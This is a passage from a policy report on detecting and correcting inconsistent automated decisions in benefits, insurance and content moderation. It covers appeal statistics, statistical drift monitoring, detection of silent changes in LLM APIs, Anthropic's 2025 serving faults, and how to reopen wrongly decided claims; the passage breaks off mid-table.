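The evidence is better for denied admissions to skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for these admissions. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing-home medicine, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024, people appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. At least 17%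 of all the denials were therefore reversed on appeal, a far more useful minimum than the lawsuit's figures provide.

The health news site DistilINFO reports that naviHealth handled about half of these requests and that insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. This makes very high reversal rates for admissions credible. However, the 97% does not cover decisions to end payment for patients already in care, which much of the lawsuit concerns. Reversal rates for other types of care were much lower. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

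The amended complaint also argues that winning an appeal cannot fix the underlying problem, because appeal bodies can restore a patient's benefits but cannot stop the insurer from using the tool. UnitedHealth accepts that independent reviewers can reinstate benefits in individual cases, but denies that appeals are futile. If the plaintiffs are right about the limits of the appeal bodies' powers, appeals can correct individual decisions but cannot determine how the insurer treats later patients.

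### The rise in errors found by VA reviewers

A veteran who disagrees with a VA decision can ask for a higher-level review before going to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. KSL published an investigation of these reviews by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The share of decisions that reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%.

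VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support in December 2021, early in this period. The tool collects medical records, scans them for keywords and writes a summary for the official who decides the claim. It also checks whether there is enough evidence and orders a medical examination if there isn't. If it wrongly treats a file as complete, the claim can reach the official without an examination the veteran needed.

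VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It attributes the rise to the number of appealed denials, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. With the same number of errors per review, four times as many reviews would have raised the number of errors from 66,000 to about 264,000, so VA's explanation could account for most of the increase. It does not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of decisions, though that share could also have risen because veterans with stronger cases became more likely to ask for a review.

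In 2025, the Board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. VA had denied his asthma claim without an examination, and the Board sent the claim back. Cases like this show that the tool can contribute to errors, but not how often it does.

NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that VA also lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration while completing more claims. VA refused 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. More refusals give more people a reason to ask for a review, and rushed staff can make the same errors as a faulty tool.

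VA's own random checks suggest that about 83% of claims are free of errors, up from 79% in 2024. Its accuracy rate for individual medical conditions is close to 94%, which is consistent with the 83% figure if a typical claim covers about three conditions (0.94³ ≈ 0.83). But VA's inspector general told NOTUS that its auditors find more errors than VA does with its limited checklist, so evidence-gathering could get worse while measured accuracy improves.

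To judge whether the tool is responsible, VA would need to publish these figures for each medical condition and year:

- how many claims it decided and refused, with the tool and without it
- how many veterans in each group asked for a review, and how many claims reviewers sent back
- how many of the errors originated in the tool's work and how many in a person's
- any changes in what reviewers count as an error

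VA extended the tool to more conditions over time, so it could compare how errors changed after a condition was added with how they changed for conditions that staff still handled without the tool. If errors rose only for the added conditions, staff losses would be an unlikely explanation. A random sample of decisions that nobody appealed would show whether errors rose in those cases too.

### A workable design for appeals

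An agency that wants appeals to reveal inconsistency needs a free and simple way to appeal, and letters that state the facts behind each refusal. It also needs to review some decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose the agency with 10,000 appeals and 8,000 reversals gives the same panel 1,000 random files from the other 990,000, and the panel finds 40 errors. The estimated error rate is then

0.8% + 0.99 × 4% ≈ 4.8%

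with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. The extra reviews take 500 hours and replace a range of 0.8% to 99.8% with one of about 3.6% to 6.0%.

The panel should not know which files come from appeals. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defends his assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. But a panel that knows most appeals succeed might assume an error before reading the file. The agency can avoid this by mixing appealed files with the others and having the panel decide each case on the original evidence before looking at anything new the claimant has sent. Recording the two verdicts separately shows how many reversals were due to an error and how many to new documents.

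When matched review finds similar claims with opposite decisions, the agency can refer them to a smaller panel that sets precedents. The panel should hear both claims together, because otherwise it might settle one without noticing that its reasoning affects the other. The best test cases have clear facts and differ only on the disputed point.

The panel has time for only a few cases, so it should start with those where a ruling would prevent the most errors. Suppose one unclear rule affects 20,000 claims and has a disagreement rate of 4%, while another affects 2,000 claims and has a rate of 50%. If each claim has one right answer, the share of wrong decisions is at least half the disagreement rate. That means at least 400 wrong decisions under the first rule and at least 500 under the second, so the panel should take a claim under the second rule first.

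Copies that make the same error will not disagree about it, so the panel should also take cases decided under rules where appeals or random reviews keep finding the same mistake. The panel needs some wrongly approved claims too, which only the random sample or an audit can provide.

Too many referrals would make the panel less useful. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec model a higher court that relies on someone else to report when a lower court disobeys it, in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*. In their model, reports are most informative when they are rare, and beyond a certain point more reports reduce compliance. Before referring a pair of claims, reviewers should therefore confirm that the claims are alike and that the conflict isn't a mistake under a clear rule, which they can correct themselves.

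Finally, the panel should publish its reasons without naming the claimants, because the outcome alone doesn't help anyone else. For example, if the panel explains that needing a rest after 20 metres counts as being unable to walk further, other claimants can check whether the ruling applies to them, and the agency can add it to the system's instructions.

### Appeals about social media posts

Content moderation already has versions of several parts of this design. Meta's Oversight Board selects cases about the company's decisions on posts and issues rulings that Meta must follow. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, a standard decision also includes recommendations, which can address a cause that affects many posts. In a 2025 case over the removal of a poem about a protest in Argentina, the Board criticised repeated over-enforcement linked to Instagram carousels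 (posts with several images). In another decision, it ruled on two cases about videos of teachers hitting children and recommended a new exception to Meta's rules.

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Responding to a recommendation does not necessarily mean changing practice, so this number alone does not show how much the Board has altered later decisions.

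The Board's cases are also a poor guide to Meta's error rate because the Board chooses them. Meta sometimes reverses its decision after the Board selects a case, as it did in 2026 over an educational video on anatomy. The Board then publishes a short summary decision. The reversal corrects the mistake in one post, but users whose appeals the Board doesn't select don't get this second review.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the platform, although those bodies cannot impose a binding decision. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, over half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

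Users can challenge both kinds of decision, so these appeals reveal mistakes in both directions. Benefit appeals reveal only wrongful refusals and awards that are too low, because people don't appeal when they are paid too much. The 59% figure still covers only disputed posts, which may be far from typical.

An earlier edition, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), reported that more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions went against the platform. That figure includes default decisions, which Appeals Centre Europe began issuing in the user's favour when a platform withheld the content. The later figure of 59% covers only cases where it saw the content, so the fall does not mean that platforms improved. In most disputes about suspended accounts, platforms still do not supply the content, so nobody outside the platforms can check whether they treat similar accounts alike.

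### When another copy decides the appeal

An organisation could save money by having another copy of its decision system decide appeals, but this would be little more than running the case again. Suppose 1,000 people appeal after being wrongly refused. For 800 of them, the system approves or refuses at random, with equal odds. It always refuses the other 200 because of an error that both copies share.

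| Round of appeals | People appealing | Approved | People still refused because of chance | People still refused because of the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A claimant who gives up after one appeal is less likely to win than one in the same position who appeals three times. The 200 people affected by the shared error never win, no matter how many times they appeal. Appeals can also create new errors. If the system is equally unstable on a claim that it rightly refused, a claimant who keeps appealing has an 87.5% chance of being wrongly approved within three rounds.

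Rerunning cases before sending the first decision, and referring conflicts to a person, would remove most of this lottery without making anyone appeal.

Shared errors do even more harm if the copy's verdicts become precedents. The organisation would see all 200 refusals upheld and might take this to confirm its reading of the rule. A model from another company might well make the same error.

EU law requires human involvement in some appeals against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that organisations make solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If the decision is based on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision, as it might for a public benefit, that law must include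 suitable safeguards. Software can help by finding similar past cases or missing documents, but the person deciding the appeal should work from the original file and have the authority to change the result.

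## Detecting change over time

Drift is a change over time in how a system decides cases of the same kind. If a supplier updates a model in June, the system may approve one claimant in May and refuse another with the same facts in July, even if all its copies agree on any given day. An agency will often notice drift as a rise in the error rate its reviewers record, but that rate can also rise when the system has not changed.

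### Four changes that look alike

Suppose reviewers usually find errors in 3% of decisions and now find them in 5%. Any of four changes could produce this rise.

The overall error rate may change because the mix of incoming cases has changed. If 80% of claims are simple, with an error rate of 2%, and 20% are complex, with a rate of 7%, the average is 3%. If the share of complex claims rises to 60%, the average becomes 5%, although the system decides each kind of claim exactly as before.

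The system may have changed, for instance through a new model version or a new line in its instructions.

The rules may have changed without anyone updating the system. If the savings limit rises from £16,000 to £20,000, the system will wrongly go on refusing claimants with £18,000 in savings.

The recorded error rate may have risen because reviewers became more thorough. If the true error rate stays at 5% but reviewers go from noticing 60% of the errors to noticing all of them, the recorded rate rises from 3% to 5%.

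To tell these changes apart, the agency can calculate the error rate for each kind of claim, run old files through the current system, and ask current reviewers to recheck old decisions without seeing the first verdict.

| What changed | Error rate within each kind of claim | Old files rerun through the system | Old decisions reviewed again under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming cases | Same | Same decisions | Same verdicts |
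| System | Higher | Different decisions | Same verdicts |
| Rules | Higher for the claims they affect | Same decisions | Same verdicts |
| Reviewer standards | Higher | Same decisions | Different verdicts |

The last comparison would have helped the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose officials could not explain why recorded jurisdictional errors had fallen sharply.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for medical AI, between changes in the patients and changes in how their data relate to the right answer. Either can lower accuracy. The paper cites a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, partly from their breathing rate and how they arrived. Its performance dropped when COVID-19 changed both. The paper also recommends keeping up with announced policy changes, since some shifts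 are predictable. A benefits agency can do this by keeping a dated log of every change to its rules, model, instructions and review checklist.

### Control charts

Error rates also move by chance, so the agency needs to know how large a movement deserves an investigation. A control chart plots the rate over time and marks the limits of its normal range. By default, the limits in SAS's *PCHART Statement*, part of a manual for statistical software, are three standard errors from the centre line. With a normal error rate of 3% and 200 reviews a week (about 10,000 a year), the upper limit is

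0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 6.6%

The chart raises an alarm at fourteen errors in a week (7%) but not at thirteen (6.5%). If nothing has changed, the chance of fourteen or more is about 0.3% each week, so the chart gives a false alarm roughly once in six years.

The chart is much worse at detecting a moderate rise. If the true error rate rises to 5% and stays there, reviewers find fourteen or more errors in only about one week in eight, so the average wait for an alarm is nearly eight weeks. In that time, an agency that issues 1,000,000 decisions a year would make about 3,000 extra wrong decisions. The chart also cannot detect an improvement, because its lower limit would be below zero.

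Some variation is predictable, such as a yearly rush of complicated claims after a tax deadline. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected value for each period and charting how far the observed value differs from it.

### Cumulative sums

The control chart judges each week separately, so it ignores the evidence in a run of slightly bad weeks. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds that evidence up. The statistician E. S. Page described it in 1954, and *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applies it to newborn babies' health scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, the steps are as follows:

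1. Choose the normal error rate, θ₀, and a higher rate worth catching, θ₁. Here they are 3% and 5%.
2. Start a running total at zero.
3. For each wrong decision, add ln(θ₁/θ₀), or 0.511. For each right one, add ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), or −0.021.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, then investigate and start again.

Each score is the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is at the higher rate than at the normal rate. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives these formulas for monitoring surgeons and adds a second total to detect improvement. Resetting the total to zero prevents a long good period from hiding a later decline.

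With 200 reviews and x errors in a week, the scores add up to

0.511x − 0.021(200 − x) ≈ 0.532(x − 7.84)

Dividing by 0.532 and rounding simplifies this to adding the week's errors to the total and subtracting 8. Eight is halfway between the 6 errors expected at a 3% error rate and the 10 expected at 5%. This matches the advice in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of course slides (Bourazas, 2026), to subtract the normal value plus half the rise to be detected. In the table, the agency raises an alarm when the total reaches 8, and the true error rate rises to 5% at the start of week 4.

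| Week | Errors in 200 reviews | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 8 = −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 + 11 − 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 + 7 − 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 + 12 − 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 + 9 − 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 + 10 − 8 | 9 (alarm) |

No week comes near fourteen errors, so the control chart would not have signaled a change. The total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the change began in week 4. The agency can check its log for anything that happened that week.

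For a fair comparison, the two methods should have similar false alarm rates. With a threshold of 8, the cumulative sum has a slightly lower rate.

| | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 6.2 years | 7.5 years |
| Average delay after a rise from 3% to 5% | 7.7 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Chance of catching a rise from 3% to 10% in the first week | 94% | 86% |

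The cumulative sum is clearly better at detecting small, lasting rises, and the control chart is slightly better at detecting sudden, large ones, so an agency might run both. Lowering the threshold to 7 would bring alarms a little sooner but would cause a false alarm about once every four years.

False alarms add up when an agency runs many charts. If it monitors 50 kinds of claim and each chart gives a false alarm every seven and a half years, the agency will get one about every eight weeks. Each kind would also get only four reviews a week, so a fault in one kind could continue for months before its chart showed it. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinical teams seldom use control charts, partly because they are unsure which one to choose.

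### Reference cases

Charts of review results reveal a change only after the system has issued faulty decisions. To catch changes earlier, the agency can keep a fixed set of reference cases and rerun them before each new model, instruction or software version goes live. It then counts every decision that switched from approval to denial or from denial to approval. It does not rely on the share of approvals, which can stay the same when switches in opposite directions cancel out.

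Some decisions will differ between runs even if the system has not changed. Suppose the set has 1,000 files, and on 80 of them the system picks between two outcomes at random, with equal odds. Any two runs will differ on about 40 files, usually between 31 and 49. If a new version differs from the old one on 55 files, something has probably changed, but a single pair of runs is not enough to identify which 15 or so of the 55 differ because of the change.

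Repeated runs can show this. Suppose the agency runs every file five times on the old version and five times on the new one. An unstable file gives five identical answers on the old version and five opposite ones on the new with probability

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

Among 80 unstable files, an average of 0.16 will switch between five approvals and five refusals by chance. If fifteen files switch from five approvals to five refusals, nearly all of those changes are real. People then need to read only those fifteen files to learn whether the new decisions are better or worse.

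A file with four approvals on the old version and one on the new is harder to interpret, so smaller shifts need a test across the whole set. In a permutation test, software randomly splits each file's ten results into an "old" and a "new" group, then measures the total difference between the groups across all files. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 990 of the shuffled ones, ordinary disagreement is unlikely to explain it.

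The two versions should run at the same time where possible, because otherwise the agency might blame the new version for differences caused by server load.

A fixed set can miss changes in several ways. If the agency drew the files at random, they will probably include none from a group as small as the 200 claimants with a particular foreign pension, so the agency should deliberately add files from small groups. The set can also miss changes to common claims. If no settled answer changes in a random set of 1,000, the new version might still decide up to 3,000 claims in a million differently, according to the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound.

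The reference set also goes out of date as new kinds of claim appear, and each change in the rules may alter some of the right answers. If staff adjust the system's instructions until it decides the reference files correctly, they may fix those files and little else, so the agency needs some files that these staff never see. When the agency replaces old files, it should run the new ones on the current version of the system first, so that it can compare the results with the next version's.

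### Changes visible without human verdicts

The agency can also compare this month's claims and decisions with last month's, without anyone checking whether the decisions are right. For inputs, it can track the share of each kind of claim, the number of missing fields or the length of the documents. For outputs, it can track the approval rate and the reasons for refusal. Feng and colleagues point out that charts of inputs work even when the true outcome arrives after a long delay or is hard to measure.

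These tests are sensitive because they use every decision. If the system approves 60% of about 19,200 claims a week, three standard errors are only 1.1 percentage points. A fall to 58% would therefore be detectable in the first week, before anyone had reviewed a claim.

Free text needs an extra step, such as using software to convert each document into a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from a typical one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* does this with medical images, flagging any image whose distance falls outside limits calculated from the training images.

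A label-free test cannot show whether a change does harm. The fall from 60% to 58% means about 385 more refusals a week. These could all be correct, if an update closed a gap that let ineligible people through, or all wrong, if it caused the system to misapply a rule. An update can also do harm without changing the totals, for instance by causing 300 wrongful refusals and 300 wrongful approvals a week. Brawand and colleagues make the same point about medical AI, where such tests can flag a possible decline but measuring it requires verdicts from clinicians.

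Outputs can change because the claimants have changed, even if the system has not. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a service that uses cumulative sums to detect when an AI tool that reads chest X-rays starts reporting a condition more or less often. The service adjusts for patients' age and sex, though according to the paper, other differences between patients may remain. A benefits agency can adjust for the kind of claim. If the approval rate drops for one kind, reviewers should examine a random sample of recent claims of that kind.

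### Silent changes in models reached over the internet

Suppliers can change a model without announcing it, so an agency that rents one over the internet may not know when to rerun its reference cases. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several substitutes for the advertised model, including a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or a different model. The switch might be deliberate or accidental. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detection as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers, but later researchers found this too expensive for continuous use.

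Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made monitoring cheaper by requesting only a single token. They send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate between requests, so the method averages them over many requests and uses a permutation test to distinguish a change in the model from this fluctuation. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at one commercial model's prices, compared with $146 for the earlier method.

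They monitored 189 services from 10 suppliers over more than four months, though most services were monitored for only part of that time. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year, with rates ranging from none at OpenAI to about two at Fireworks. Of the 37, 34 affected models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. No supplier confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it requires.

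*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for inputs on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature close to zero, a small change in the model can break such a tie completely, so that an input that used to give each of two answers half the time then gives only one. The same change has almost no effect on an input where one first token is clearly the most likely.

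Suppose the monitor sends each of five tied inputs three times. If the model is unchanged, the three answers to any one input have a 1/4 chance of all matching, so the chance of this happening for all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

Suitable inputs were found for about three quarters of 131 services. In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 services over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the monitor had no access to the first token.

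An agency can apply the same principle to its reference cases by keeping a separate set of borderline claims as an early warning. Those claims will exaggerate the effect of a change, so the agency still needs the ordinary set to estimate how many claimants the change affects.

A supplier might also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that first corrects for legitimate differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, and then looks for answers that are still unusual. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 conditions tested. An agency that runs such a test every day would need a stricter alarm threshold, because a 6.9% rate means about two false alarms a month.

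*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier could spot specially constructed requests and send only those to the advertised model. A request containing just the letter "x" is easy to spot. Reference cases that look like ordinary claims are harder to spot, so an agency might run the cheap one-letter test every hour and some disguised reference cases every week.

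### Audits that must survive an update

An outside audit of a system can take months, and by the time it is finished the owner may have replaced the model. One solution is Yan and Zhang's method of choosing audit cases, which limits how far the owner can change the system afterwards. But Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that it is too restrictive. If the model must keep the same answers on all the audited cases, it has to stay almost the same, which rules out any meaningful update.

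One proposal is for the model's owner to tell the auditor which family of models it may switch to. The auditor then estimates the property under audit, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups, and identifies models in that family with the same gap. The auditor has to find only one such model in the weaker version of the task and all of them in the stronger version. Both versions are provably possible when the family has a finite number of models, but not for every infinite family.

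This lets an owner improve its model without invalidating the audit, but it does not keep individual decisions consistent. Suppose a system approves 60% of claims in each of two groups, both before and after an update. The gap between the groups is zero both times, yet the new model could reverse up to 80% of the decisions by approving everyone the old model refused and refusing two thirds of the people the old model approved. The agency therefore also needs to rerun reference cases. An agency that rents a language model also cannot name the family in advance, because it does not know what the supplier will release next. It can instead tie each audit result to a model version and repeat the audit when too many reference cases change.

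### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how copies of the same model gave answers of different quality for weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of hardware, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each. In August and early September 2025, three faults overlapped.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About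 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted also depended on where customers bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% through Amazon and was less than 0.0004% through Google.

The second fault, which began on 25 August, was a wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

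The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, also released on 25 August. The code exposed an error in the compiler for Google's chips that sometimes excluded the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the error, and Anthropic had removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause.

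Anthropic was running standard tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users. The tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it relied too heavily on tests whose results varied a lot by chance. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

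The routing fault would have been just as hard for a benefits agency to find. If 0.8% of its decisions came from the wrong servers and half of those were wrong, its error rate would rise from 3% to only about 3.4%. In a run of 1,000 reference cases, about eight would reach the wrong servers. If the agency ran each file five times, one odd answer would look like ordinary disagreement. Comparing servers would expose the fault much faster, but usually only the supplier knows which server handled a request. The agency can at least record the supplier, model version and time of each decision.

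Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached the last platform on 18 September. It reversed the other two changes, switched to an exact but slightly slower method of choosing tokens, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that handle real users' requests. The company still asks users to report bad answers, since their reports helped it isolate the faults.

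## Correcting divergent decisions and preventing new ones

When Anthropic repaired its servers in September 2025, later answers improved, but the repair did not change decisions its customers had already made based on bad answers. An agency that discovers two conflicting decisions has to correct past decisions as well as change the system.

### One conflict, from discovery to repair

In the earlier example of the benefit for people who cannot walk more than 20 metres, matched review finds two claimants, Anna and Beth, who can each walk 20 metres but then have to rest before going further. The system approved Anna's claim in March and refused Beth's in April.

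Reviewers check both files for a relevant difference that the records omit, such as a doctor's note saying that Beth needs the rest only on bad days. They find none. The rule does not say whether a rest counts, so the agency sends both claims to its precedent panel, which decides that both women qualify.

Staff then look for the cause by running each file ten times on the version of the system that decided it. Mixed answers would point to chance. If the system approves Anna every time and refuses Beth every time, the cause is a difference between the files, which staff can find by swapping one element at a time. For example, suppose Beth wrote that she can carry on after a break, while Anna wrote that she has to stop after 20 metres. If replacing Beth's sentence with Anna's turns the refusal into an approval, the system is reacting to the wording.

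The agency can now award Beth the benefit, with arrears, without waiting for the rest of the repair. It also adds the ruling to the system's instructions and tests the new version on old files. In these tests, claims like Beth's should succeed. Claims just outside the ruling, such as one from a person who walks 60 metres before resting, should still fail, and decisions on the agency's reference cases should not change.

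VA's automated survivor claims are an example of an incomplete repair. VA closed the 2020 report about missing evidence lists without changing the software, although, as the VA Office of Inspector General points out, software with a defective rule keeps producing the same fault. VA also ran reviews after system changes and when it suspected trends, but in the year the auditors examined, neither type led to a recommendation for improving the automation. The auditors themselves did not recommend that VA find the roughly 400 wrong payments outside their sample.

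### Searching for everyone else affected

A look-back is a search through past decisions for other people affected by an error the agency has found. The agency can search in several ways, and each misses different claims.

A search by shared facts finds claims that mention a walking limit of about 20 metres or a need to rest, but misses claims where the system recorded the distance wrongly. A search by rule path finds every claim that the system refused under the walking rule, whatever facts it recorded. However, this search relies on the recorded reason, which can vary between runs even when the decision does not, as Shergadwala found. A search by model version finds everything decided since a given update. It works well for a fault with a known start date, but it returns many irrelevant claims and misses any fault older than the update.

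Suppose the agency refused 20,000 claims under the walking rule last year, and a search by shared facts picks out 6,000 of them. Staff rerun those claims with the new instructions, and the system approves 1,500. People then check 300 randomly chosen claims from each group.

| Refused claims | Number | Checked | Wrongly refused in the sample | Estimated wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rerun approves them | 1,500 | 300 | 270 | 1,350 |
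| The rerun still refuses them | 4,500 | 300 | 6 | 90 |
| Outside the search | 14,000 | 300 | 0 | At most about 140 |

The rerun finds most of the people affected, but if the agency simply accepted its results, it would wrongly approve about 150 claims. It should have people confirm the other 1,200 changed decisions, which would take 600 hours. Reading the remaining 4,200 claims that the rerun still refuses would take 2,100 hours and find only about 84 more errors. It is cheaper to work out what the six errors in that sample have in common and search again. (The estimate of 90 is rough, because six errors in 300 files are compatible with anything from about 40 to 190.)

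Rerunning the 6,000 claims on the old version too would show which refusals were stable and which were due to chance. If many refusals change on that version, the wording cannot be the only cause.

### Which closed cases to reopen

Equal treatment is a strong reason to reopen all the wrongful refusals. The people refused were in the same position as Anna and would have been paid if they had described their circumstances differently. The reasons against reopening them are that claimants and the agency need to treat a decision as settled at some point, evidence gets harder to check as it ages, and staff who reopen old claims have less time to decide new ones.

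The weight given to finality should depend on the cost of reopening decisions. HMRC's state pension error came to about £6 per taxpayer, so spending half an hour of staff time on each file would have cost more than the error, but software can recalculate millions of these amounts. Beth's benefit might be worth thousands of pounds a year, which easily justifies a manual check.

Mistaken grants are harder to correct. Suppose the panel had ruled that people who can continue after a rest do not qualify, and that Anna had already received £100 a week for two years. Reclaiming the £10,400 would put her in the same position as Beth. But Anna told the truth, and she may have spent the money, turned down work or moved to a more expensive flat because she trusted the decision. Paying Beth would also treat them equally, but would extend the mistake to everyone in their position.

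Where the law leaves the agency a choice, one workable policy is to correct the future and protect honest claimants' past.

| Closed decision | Past payments | Future payments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal under a clear rule | Pay full arrears | Start |
| Refusal under an unclear rule that a later ruling settles in the claimant's favour | Pay arrears back to a published date | Start |
| Mistaken grant to an honest claimant | Do not reclaim | Stop, after notice and a chance to object |
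| Grant based on a false statement | Reclaim | Stop |

This leaves some inequality, since Anna keeps £10,400 that Beth never received. It is probably worth accepting, because the agency made the mistake and is better able to absorb the loss.

By law, VA can undo a finding in a claimant's favour only if it is a "clear and unmistakable error", so an official who would merely have weighed the evidence differently has to accept the finding. This rule protects claimants less when the decision letter does not list the findings, as is the case with most of VA's automated letters.

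### Records that make a rerun possible

An agency can rerun a case only if it has kept everything that went into the decision:

- the file as it arrived, and the text that software extracted from it
- any passages or outside data that the system retrieved
- the rules, guidance and instructions in force that day
- the model's name, version, supplier and settings
- the answer, its stated reasons, and its probability or vote count
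- later reviews, appeals and corrections

Keeping the original documents alone is not enough, because a rerun that repeats the search may retrieve different passages.

Missing settings also make results harder to generalise. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed another researcher's published runs of GPT-4.1. The files did not record the temperature, which strongly affects how much answers vary, so the findings apply only to the way those runs were collected.

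An agency may lose access to a rented model when the supplier retires it. Before that happens, the agency can run a random set of recent cases through the model several times and save the answers. Investigators can later use those answers to measure how stable the old version was, but they will not be able to run new cases on it. If the model's weights are public, the agency can avoid this problem by keeping a copy. VA faces a similar choice with its own software, which it is replacing with a new platform. If it does not keep a working copy of the old software, tracing the cause of an old error will be much harder.

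### Comparing ways to prevent new conflicts

| Method | How it reduces conflict | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic computation | The same file always gets the same answer | Slower software and control of the servers | Like claims in different words can still get different answers |
| Majority vote over several runs | Random variation averages out | One model run per vote | If the usual answer is wrong, it becomes more common |
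| Clearer rules | Fewer readings are possible | Time from people who know the law | The meaning can shift |
| Decided cases in the instructions | The system has a worked answer for typical facts | Longer instructions and regular upkeep | A wrong ruling spreads, or the system applies a right one too widely |
| Retraining | The model's usual answers change | Many confirmed cases and a full retest | Other decisions change as well |
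| Sending unstable cases to people | A person settles what the system cannot | About half an hour per case | Stable errors never reach anyone |

### Deterministic computation

Software that always adds numbers in the same order makes a look-back easier, because a rerun then reproduces the original decision exactly.

It would not have helped Beth, however, because two files with different wording can have different fixed answers. The fixed answer may also be an unusual one. The deterministic version might always refuse a claim that the system would approve 70% of the time with random sampling.

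Turning off a model's random sampling can also make its answers worse. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which compared models' ratings of text with human judgments, found a trade-off between giving the same rating every time and giving an accurate one.

### Voting over several runs

A majority vote runs the same file several times and issues the most common answer. Suppose the system approves a claim on 70% of runs. With three runs, the chance of at least two approvals is

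0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

More runs push the result closer to certainty.

| Runs per claim | Chance of approval | Chance that two such claims get different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
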